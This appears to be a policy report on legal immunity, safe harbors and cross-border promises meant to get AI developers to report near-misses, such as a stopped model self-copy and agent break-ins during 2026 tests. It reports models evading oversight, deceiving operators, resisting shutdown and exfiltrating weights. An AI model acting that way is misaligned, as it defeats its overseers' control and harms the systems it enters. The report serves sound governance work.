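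But the policy waives criminal charges, and most near-misses are probably not crimes. The federal computer fraud law mainly covers intentional access, and a developer doesn't usually intend its model to escape. A promise not to prosecute is therefore worth most to a developer whose managers knew the danger and went ahead, but aggravating circumstances could disqualify that developer. The policy also excludes disclosures that a company already had to make to the department. The White House's statement that notification was "not optional" probably creates no such obligation, but a binding rule requiring developers to notify prosecutors could.

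### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers much more, because it combines a duty to report with limits on how anyone may use the report. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June, and PolicyRisk's *HR9477* (2026) lists George Whitesides, a California Democrat, as a cosponsor since August.

The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers the law covers. A covered developer would have seven days to report certain events after it knew, or reasonably believed, that they had occurred. These include a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown, gain unauthorized access or send its weights outside a testing environment. They also include the theft of model weights and the discovery that a model has dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking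 or biological weapons.

The bill also has a narrow near-miss clause. It covers an event that was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk, but was prevented only by luck or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards. For example, a developer would have to report that its model gave working instructions for a dangerous weapon to a user who turned out to have no interest in building one. The clause would not apply if the developer's filter had blocked the instructions.

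The stopped copy would not fall under the near-miss clause, because the developer's own staff stopped it. It would still be reportable as an attempt to gain unauthorized access, and probably as an attempt to send weights outside. The bill exempts behavior that appears only because an evaluation was designed to elicit it and that doesn't indicate how the model would act after release. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that copied itself during a test for self-copying, but would have to report one that did so during a test for something else.

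The initial report, due within seven days, would include the cause only as far as the developer knows it, and the developer would file supplemental reports as it learns more. A developer that needs six weeks to find out why stopping the copy took forty minutes could therefore still report on time.

In return, the bill would keep the report, and anything created solely to prepare it, out of evidence and discovery in any civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer. No federal, state or local government could use the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The information would be exempt from public-records laws, and sending it would not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.

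The government could still use information "obtained independently of the report" to hold the developer liable for the event. This protection comes close to derivative-use immunity and is stronger than that of CIRCIA, which lets prosecutors use a report as a lead. But the bill leaves open who would have to prove that evidence was obtained independently, so Justice Marshall's objection in *Kastigar* applies here too.

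In the earlier example, derivative-use immunity and a bar on discovery together made reporting cheaper than concealment, at $3.5 million against $4 million. The bill would also raise the cost of concealment. It sets civil penalties of up to $2 million and treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate offense. If a developer's silence counts as a continuing violation, 70 days of it could bring $140 million in penalties. At a 5% chance of exposure, that would add $7 million to the expected cost of concealment.

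The largest gap in the protection is an exception that would let agencies use a report to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department, which put export controls on two Anthropic models in June, would receive the reports. The bill bars the use of a report to "regulate" the developer, but the department could argue that an export control prevents a risk. Losing a product for several weeks could cost a developer far more than a fine. Congress could not just remove the exception, because an agency that learns of a dangerous model has to be able to act. It could require agencies to choose the least costly measure that deals with the danger and to lift it once the developer has fixed the fault.

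The bill would also require the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of every report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing and otherwise within 30 days. The bill sets no penalty for a leak from one of these offices, and a developer could lose customers over a leaked report even though no court would admit it as evidence.

The bill omits several requirements that would make the reports more useful. It doesn't require developers to monitor their tests, so a developer could avoid the duty to report by not monitoring them. It doesn't require developers to keep logs, although the Secretary could demand any that exist. It also doesn't require anyone to notify people whose systems a model has entered, or to send anonymized warnings to other developers. The Secretary could probably add some of these requirements by regulation.

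The bill will lapse if it has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

### Other proposals

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. It combines them with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and plans for fixing failures, with later checks on the fixes. The pilot's success would depend on how officials could use an investigator's findings. If the regulator could use all the findings from an investigation prompted by a report to impose a penalty, the developer would have only use immunity, which was not enough in the earlier example. A pilot could test two versions of the rule and compare the reports each one produced. EPA never collected this kind of evidence for its own policy.

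An earlier paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggested protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposed something like a bond, which each developer would pay before joining and get back in stages if it took part in good faith. A bond would help with small developers, which might not have the assets to pay a large penalty for concealment, because the scheme would already hold the money. It would not make concealed events more likely to be discovered.

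Developers have also agreed to share some information with each other about exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes this agreement and reports that details of how companies use it were unclear. It was arranged through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A private agreement cannot limit what regulators or plaintiffs do with a warning, so a cautious lawyer might still advise a developer to say little.

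Some similar-looking proposals would protect developers whether or not they report near-misses. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would limit civil lawsuits over errors that AI products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation, including the product's known limitations, and keep it up to date. But the immunity covers harm to the professionals' clients, and a developer could qualify without disclosing that a model had nearly escaped during a test.

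General relief of this kind can also weaken the incentive to report. If lawsuits would fail anyway, a developer loses less when a concealed event comes out and gains less from a safe harbor for reporting it. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the American privacy organization EPIC, criticizes some senators' proposal to reduce technology companies' liability and states' enforcement powers while the danger from AI is growing. That objection is much weaker against a shield that covers only the report, since victims could still sue on other evidence.

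Safe harbors for outside researchers would stop a developer from suing someone who tests its model in good faith and reports a flaw, or from closing that person's account. The developer would give up a legal claim without reducing its own legal exposure. Such a safe harbor could still affect the developer's choice about whether to report, by making it more likely that an outsider would find a fault first. It would not help with the stopped copy, because no outside researcher could have seen an internal test.

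The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would set up federal incident reporting, independent audits and an emergency authority over dangerous models. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists these as the core of the bill, along with a limited override of state law for three specific functions, and does not list immunity for developers that report incidents. An override could help these developers indirectly by leaving fewer authorities to act on the same report. But Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the revised bill would not override stronger state laws.

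### Investigations of companies that had disclosed

The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both reported, while another part of the US government was considering protection for developers that report. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

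It is unclear whether disclosure prompted the inquiry. A connection is likely, because the commission asked about safety incidents and began the inquiry in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of the break-ins. But the commission could also have been responding to complaints about privacy or other products. OpenAI's breach would have attracted attention even if the company had not published its account, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

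Even if the connection were a coincidence, it would probably discourage developers from reporting. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is also one of the four leaders of the task force that demanded prompt reports. A developer that tells the task force about a near-miss is therefore telling the head of an agency that may be investigating it, without the separation between reporting and enforcement that makes NASA's aviation system work.

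The connection between disclosure and investigation is stronger in Europe. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents, and by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contained and tested their models. The victims of the break-ins by Anthropic's agents had noticed nothing, so the Commission would probably have had little to ask Anthropic about if the company had not disclosed them.

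Google and Meta had also disclosed break-ins, but the report did not name them, so disclosure alone does not explain which companies the Commission chose. The Commission may have picked the cases with the most published detail or the ones it considered most serious. If it picked the most detailed cases, developers would learn to publish less. Even an investigation that ends without a fine could discourage reports, as the trial of the Dutch controllers apparently did.

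Anthropic and OpenAI may have a defense that doesn't depend on having reported. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the 2026 tests, according to The Next Web. But it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agents reached live systems, and the developers could reply that they never meant to test there.

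### Authorities that a federal promise would not bind

A developer with users around the world has to consider everyone who could act on its report. The table compares the planned presidential memorandum with the AI Incident Reporting Act.

| Who might act | Under the memorandum | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Federal regulators | Each agency would set its own policy | Could not use the report to regulate or punish, with exceptions for safety and for enforcing the reporting duty |
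| State attorneys general | Free to act | Could act only on independent information |
| Customers, victims and investors | Free to sue and to seek the report | Free to sue, but could not obtain or use the report |
| Congressional committees | Free to hold hearings | Free to hold hearings, with ten leaders and chairs told of each report |
| European Commission and other foreign authorities | Free to act | Free to act |

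The memorandum has a serious gap because it doesn't cover state attorneys general. Miller notes that they are applying existing privacy and consumer protection laws to AI incidents, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI soon after the Hugging Face breach. California and New York can also penalize a developer that reports to the federal government but not to them. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own. If California accepted reports made under a federal law with strong protections, a developer could file once and keep those protections.

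A later administration could also withdraw the memorandum. Suppose a developer reports the stopped copy in 2027 because an agency has promised not to penalize reporters, and a new president cancels the policy in 2029. The developer might argue in court that it relied on the promise, but a signed agreement covering its own report would give it a much stronger case. Agencies could offer such agreements under the memorandum, as the Justice Department does for cartel members.

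Neither the memorandum nor the bill could bind the European Commission, which can demand records directly from a developer that sells its models in the EU. Even if the developer could withhold its US report from the public and US courts, it might still have to answer the same questions from the Commission. The US and the EU could solve this problem by each agreeing not to use reports made to the other as evidence of a breach. Until they do, a developer that reports the stopped copy to the US government has to assume that the Commission may find out and open its own case.

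## Would states protect a rival state's developers?

The United States and the EU are allies, so they could probably agree not to use each other's reports as evidence. The United States and China would find it much harder to agree on this, because they compete in AI and military power and either might gain by exploiting the other's reports. But each also has good reason to want the other's warnings, since a model that escapes in one country can reach servers in the other within seconds.

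### Three separate promises

Suppose the developer that stopped the copy is Chinese and the outside server belongs to an American cloud company. The developer tells its own regulator, and the Chinese government considers warning the US government. The US government could use the warning to charge the developer under American computer fraud law. If the two countries had agreed to prohibit self-copying, it could cite the warning as proof that China broke the agreement. It could also stop the developer from buying American chips. If the US government promised not to do one of these things, it could still do the others.

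| Promise | What the rival state gives up | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from penalties | Fines and charges against the foreign developer under its own law | Developers with staff, servers or customers in the rival state |
| Protection from a finding of breach | Treating the report as proof that the developer's home state broke an agreement | The home government, which decides whether to pass the report on |
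| Protection from retaliation | Sanctions, export controls and similar measures in response to the report | Developers that depend on the rival's technology |

American and Chinese developers need different things from this list. The leading American developers sell little or nothing in China, so a Chinese promise not to fine them would give them little protection. Chinese developers have more to fear from retaliation, because Washington decides which American chips they can buy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, though Chinese companies had ordered few. If the two states exchanged identical promises, Chinese developers would probably gain more, and Washington might want something else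 in return.

### Would reports come without protection?

The argument for reciprocal protection has three premises: a state will not receive reports of near-misses in a rival's laboratories unless it protects the developers that send them, a warning is worth more to the state than the chance to punish the sender, and the sender can believe the promise of protection. If all three are true, each state gains by protecting the other's developers as long as the other does the same.

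The developers that disclosed break-ins in 2026 had no immunity, but in most cases an outsider already knew about the break-in. Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary system would persuade developers to share near-misses that could hurt their reputation, and conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure. If they are right, immunity may not be enough to get developers to report near-misses, and a legal duty might work without it.

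But a legal duty only makes the developer report to its own government. No domestic law makes that government tell a rival, and it faces much the same choice as the developer did. If the rival would treat a warning as an admission of fault, the government has reason to pass on only events that the rival could discover anyway. The premise is therefore weak for reports within a country but much stronger for reports between countries.

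Fear of a rival state could also discourage a developer from making the original report. In the earlier example, the evidence rules in the AI Incident Reporting Act reduced the cost of reporting to $3.5 million, compared with $4 million for concealing the near-miss, before counting the bill's new penalties. If reporting carried a 1% chance that a rival state would shut the developer out of a market worth $50 million, the expected loss of $500,000 would cancel that difference.

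The kind of danger matters too. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that reporting systems may work better for risks that everyone who reports wants to reduce, or when governments combine them with safe harbors or other incentives. The US and Chinese governments would both want to know about a flaw that lets models copy themselves across the internet, but neither would volunteer that one of its own developers had accidentally built a model exceptionally good at attacking power grids. A promise of immunity would be unlikely to change that.

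Employees could give a rival state some of the same information. Beri and Baker suggest that an international whistleblower program could deter states from cheating on an AI agreement by making discovery more likely. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would protect employees, contractors, officials and their relatives, and would void any contract that forbade them to speak. But an engineer who tells foreigners about her country's most advanced models risks a charge of espionage at home, and the treaty would protect her only if her own government honored it when her disclosure was embarrassing.

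### What a warning is worth

Whether a state should protect the sender of a warning depends on how often it expects to receive another. Suppose that in each round, a developer in each of two states has a near-miss and its government warns the other state. The state that receives a warning gains 3 points, and the sender loses 1 because the warning reveals something about the model. The receiving state can also exploit the warning, for instance by sanctioning the developer, in which case it gains 2 more points and the sender loses 4.

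| | State B protects | State B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **State A protects** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
| **State A exploits** | A gains 4, B loses 2 | Neither gains |

In a single round, A and B each do better by exploiting the warning, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with nothing, although a warning is worth more (3 points) than the chance to punish (2 points). The premise is true in this example but doesn't support the conclusion, because a state that exploits a warning keeps that warning and loses only later ones.

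Now suppose the states expect to deal with each other again, and that either will stop sending warnings for good once the other exploits one. A state that exploits a warning gets 4 points now and nothing afterwards, while a state that protects the sender gets 2 points in every round. If there is a 50% chance of another round after each one, both choices give the same expected points. Above 50%, protecting is better. At 90%, a state can expect ten rounds worth 20 points, so it should protect the sender unless exploiting one warning would gain it over 18 points more than protecting would in that round.

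This result assumes that each state can tell when the other has exploited a warning. Sanctions are public, but an intelligence agency that studies a report for hacking ideas leaves no sign. With a 90% chance of another round, a state still does better by protecting warnings than by secretly exploiting every one, as long as its rival has at least an 11% chance of noticing each time. If secret exploitation gains 6 points per warning instead of 2, the chance of noticing must be at least a third, which seems optimistic when an intelligence agency is trying to hide what it does.

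AI reports could be unusually valuable to exploit. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety technology often has other uses. A full account of how a model escaped would also show how to repeat the escape, so governments would have to send warnings that told developers what to check without explaining each step. A shared database of such accounts would be an obvious target for spies, and experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that reporting systems themselves could be attacked.

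The example also assumes that the two states send the same number of warnings. The developers involved in the break-ins disclosed in the summer of 2026 were all American. If State A sends three warnings for every one it receives, it gains nothing even when State B protects them all. American officials could reasonably object that a reciprocal arrangement would mostly send information to China.

The best reply is that a state can benefit from its rival's safety. RAND recounts that during the Cold War the United States shared technology for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorized use with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have endangered Americans. If an escaped Chinese model could damage American networks, an American warning that prevented the escape would offset some of its drawbacks for the United States, even if China never sent a warning back. RAND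 also observes that earlier contact helped the two superpowers cooperate, and that a lack of contact was an obstacle when the United States considered similar help for China and Pakistan.

### Whether a rival could believe the promise

To be believed, a state has to convince its rival that the arrangement will last, and the history of US–China talks on AI is discouraging. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that these talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In terms of the example, officials would have been unwise to put the chance of another round at 90%.

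Protection from penalties is the easiest promise to make credible, because a legislature can write it into law and a developer can rely on it in court. A promise not to retaliate is the hardest, because governments have many reasons to control exports and do not have to prove why they did so. For example, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on November 16, 2026, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. If a Chinese developer had reported a stopped copy the previous week, nobody outside the US government could have known whether the report influenced the decision.

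A narrower promise would be easier to check. A state could agree that, for a year after a developer's report, it would take new measures against that developer by name only if it could show a neutral expert supporting evidence that did not come from the report. The state could still restrict exports to the whole country, which is a large gap because the November restrictions covered Chinese companies in general. But the promise would at least prevent a state from singling out a developer for having sent a warning.

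### Immunity stops at the border

Even a state that keeps its word can't promise how other states will act. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this limit in *United States v. Balsys* (1998). Aloyzas Balsys, who had immigrated to New York in 1961, refused to tell the Justice Department what he had done in wartime Lithuania. He feared prosecution in Lithuania, Israel or Germany, though he did not claim that his answers could incriminate him under American law. The trial judge agreed that the danger from Lithuania and Israel was real but still ordered him to testify.

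The Supreme Court upheld that order by seven votes to two, ruling that the Fifth Amendment does not cover fear of foreign prosecution. Five of the justices added the practical point that American courts cannot enforce immunity abroad, so if such fear were a valid reason for silence, the government would have nothing to offer the witness.

Within the United States, immunity granted in one jurisdiction can apply in another. Since *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), federal prosecutors have been unable to use testimony that a state government compelled, because the same constitutional privilege binds both governments. The United States and China share no such law, so they would need a treaty. Until they have one, an engineer who explained under an American immunity order why stopping the copy took forty minutes could have her answers used against her in a foreign court.

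Companies that confess to cartels face the same problem. No authority can grant leniency on behalf of another, so a company that fixed prices worldwide has to apply separately in each jurisdiction. The French company Rhône-Poulenc won leniency in the United States for exposing a worldwide vitamin cartel in 1999. In 2001 the European Commission gave its successor, Aventis, full immunity over vitamins A and E, but fined it about €5 million over vitamin D3, where it had not been the one to come forward. The EU has since made it easier for companies that apply to the Commission to hold their place in line at national authorities, by letting them send those authorities short summary applications.

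The vitamin case also shows that a state will protect a foreign company that reports to it. But the United States had a strong reason to, because the confession helped it collect record fines from the Swiss and German members of the cartel. When a foreign developer reports a near-miss, there is no other offender to punish. Separate applications would also be riskier for an AI developer, because each one would give another government an account of what the developer's model can do. The US Justice Department does not pass a leniency applicant's information to foreign authorities without the applicant's consent, and this practice would be worth copying. A developer could then send other governments a short warning and give the full explanation only to its own.

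### South Korea, Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The closest precedents for sparing a state that admits a breach come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not use civilian nuclear programs to make weapons. If the agency's 35-country Board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

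On August 23, 2004, South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The government said it had discovered the work only that June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists had made only a fifth of a gram but had enriched some of it to 77%, not far below the level typically used in weapons.

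The disclosure was only partly voluntary. In 1997 inspectors had found plutonium traces at a Seoul reactor that did not match any declared activity, and South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment that produced them until March 2004. It had also turned down two requests to visit its laser center, in 2002 and 2003. The August disclosure came with a fuller declaration that a new inspection agreement required. Inspectors then found more uranium work that the declaration had left out.

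South Korea risked a formal finding of breach and a referral to the Security Council but received neither. The Board called the failure to report "of serious concern" but noted that the quantities were small and welcomed the country's cooperation (IAEA, 2004).

An exile group, rather than Iran itself, revealed Iran's undeclared nuclear sites in August 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council then adopted six resolutions against Iran. The contrast with South Korea seems to show that states benefit from disclosure, but two other cases complicate the comparison. Goldschmidt (2009), who had been in charge of the agency's inspections, covers all four cases in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*.

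| State | How the activity came to light | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The government disclosed some of it after years of inquiries | Expressed serious concern, with no finding or referral |
| Egypt | The agency noticed signs of it in published documents | Made no finding or referral |
| Libya | The government admitted a weapons program | Found a breach and told the Security Council "for information purposes only" |
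| Iran | An exile group revealed it | Found a breach after three years and referred the case |

Egypt received much the same treatment as South Korea even though it had not come forward first. Iran also won a delay in November 2003 by promising to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. Cooperation after discovery seems to have mattered at least as much as coming forward first. Politics seems to have mattered too, because South Korea was then taking part in talks on North Korea's weapons and a referral would have been embarrassing. Goldschmidt considers South Korea and Egypt clearly in breach and the Board's leniency a bad precedent. Iran later used that precedent to argue that the agency was treating it unfairly. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) makes a similar complaint, that the agency never asked whether South Korea's secret experiments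 had a military purpose.

Goldschmidt would have the Board record every breach and, when a state has cooperated, report it for information only, as the Board did with Libya. This would protect a state that discloses from retaliation but not from a finding of breach. An advantage for AI is that other states could see that the rule applied to everyone. But it would also be harder for the home government, which would have to accept a public finding over a private company's actions.

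Libya received the most for its disclosure. The United States began lifting sanctions in 2004 and removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. In 2011, however, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's government, and North Korea's foreign ministry cited Libya's disarmament as a mistake. NATO had intervened over the government's attacks on its own people, not the weapons it had admitted to, but that difference may not matter to a state deciding whether to disclose.

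South Korea's case resembles AI in that its government said scientists had acted without its knowledge, as Beijing or Washington might say of a private developer. The main difference is that uranium and plutonium leave traces for decades, so South Korea had reason to expect discovery, whereas a developer can delete its logs. The Security Council would also be of little use against the two leading AI powers. The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council again on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to three, but *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026) explains that sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. The United States and China could each veto measures against itself, so the threat to each is that the other will act alone.

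### Ozone, nuclear accidents and ships at sea

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the most developed procedure for states that report themselves. A state that cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts" can explain why in writing. A committee of ten member states then recommends an amicable solution to the full membership. The members can offer money and technical help, issue a caution or suspend the state's privileges under the treaty, including trade privileges.

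Russia and several of its neighbors used this route in 1995, when they said they would miss the deadline for ending production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Russia risked losing trade and funding. It received more time, and international money to close its factories, but it also faced limits on its exports, which it objected to. It ended production in 2000. The procedure offers no immunity, since members can choose the same measures whether or not a state reports itself, but in practice they have mostly chosen help over punishment.

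Parts of this would transfer to AI, especially answering a report with a repair plan. But Russia was admitting that it could not afford to comply, not that it had a dangerous new ability, and nobody could have gained a military advantage from the details of its refrigerant factories. The treaty's members could also offer Russia money it needed, whereas a leading AI developer can usually pay for its own repairs.

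In the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorized event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. A warning would reveal an embarrassing loss of control, and the agreement promised no leniency in return. Each side still had enough reason to send one, because it made the other less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. A Lawfare article proposes a similar agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, which could also require notice of major training runs.

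This logic works well for an AI model that has already escaped. If a Chinese model were moving through American hospital networks, Beijing would want Washington to know that it had not ordered an attack. With the stopped copy, the danger is over and the other side has seen nothing it could misread. A warning would help the rival's developers but would not protect the sender from suspicion, so the logic of the 1971 agreement gives the sender no reason to issue one.

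The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed in 1972, after years of American and Soviet warships harassing and sometimes hitting each other. It set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together. It also required the two navies to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, and to review those incidents at yearly meetings. A navy that admitted a captain's mistake risked a diplomatic protest, but it could usually settle the matter with fellow professionals, away from politicians and the press. Yearly meetings between AI engineers could build the same kind of trust and give both states a reason to expect to deal with each other again. But both navies had generally witnessed the incidents they discussed, whereas only one side knows about a near-miss in a laboratory.

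### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, no state had publicly offered a rival's developers safe harbor, amnesty or use immunity in return for reports of AI near-misses. The United States and China had agreed only to set up a way to send such reports.

After the Geneva talks, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in late 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official contact on AI resumed in 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported discussions during trade consultations in September. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ABC News' *China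 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), are almost identical, and neither mentions protection for the developer or state that sends an alert. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). A fuller version of the ChinaTechNews story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that neither government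 had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this a major achievement of the trip, but AsiaOne's account of his remarks doesn't mention the incident channel. According to a commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, competition could overshadow the dialogue, and China had not publicly set out its own agenda.

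Researchers have suggested how the channel might work. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends notification procedures and joint reviews after an incident, with industry representatives taking part. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes an option in which the State Department would lead on the American side. The proposal closest to reciprocal protection, *Incident reporting*, argues that mistrust makes a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system the most feasible. But it would have developers from both countries review the reports together, which would reveal a developer's most sensitive failures to its direct competitors. The term "non-punitive" also leaves open whether a state could tighten export controls.

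China offers some leniency to companies that report cybersecurity incidents. Its rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. Authorities have discretion to reduce or waive an operator's liability if it took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported as the rules require. They punish concealment more severely when it leads to serious harm. The rules apply to operators in China, apparently whoever owns them, so an American company with servers in Shanghai might qualify for leniency. But it would get relief only from Chinese penalties and only after an incident that had caused harm, so the rules wouldn't cover the stopped copy.

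Another Chinese rule could prevent a warning altogether. Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to tell the industry ministry about security flaws within 48 hours. It also forbids anyone to share details of an undisclosed flaw with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. If a Chinese developer's model used such a flaw to start copying itself, the developer could tell the American company that made the software, but apparently not the US government or another American developer. Beijing would have to send the warning itself or create an exception.

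Most other countries are not ready to exchange near-misses either. A government that receives few near-miss reports at home has little to offer a rival in exchange. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31. It found that fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, with especially clear gaps in exchanging information across borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions, two of them from the EU, that set both a deadline for reporting a serious incident and a consequence for missing it.

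Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The least demanding promise they could add to the channel is that neither state will treat an alert as an admission that the other has broken an agreement. They would concede very little for now, because the two countries have no agreement on self-copying or most other dangerous behavior by AI models. The promise may be easier to accept before they agree on red lines than afterward, when one of them may already have a near-miss to hide.
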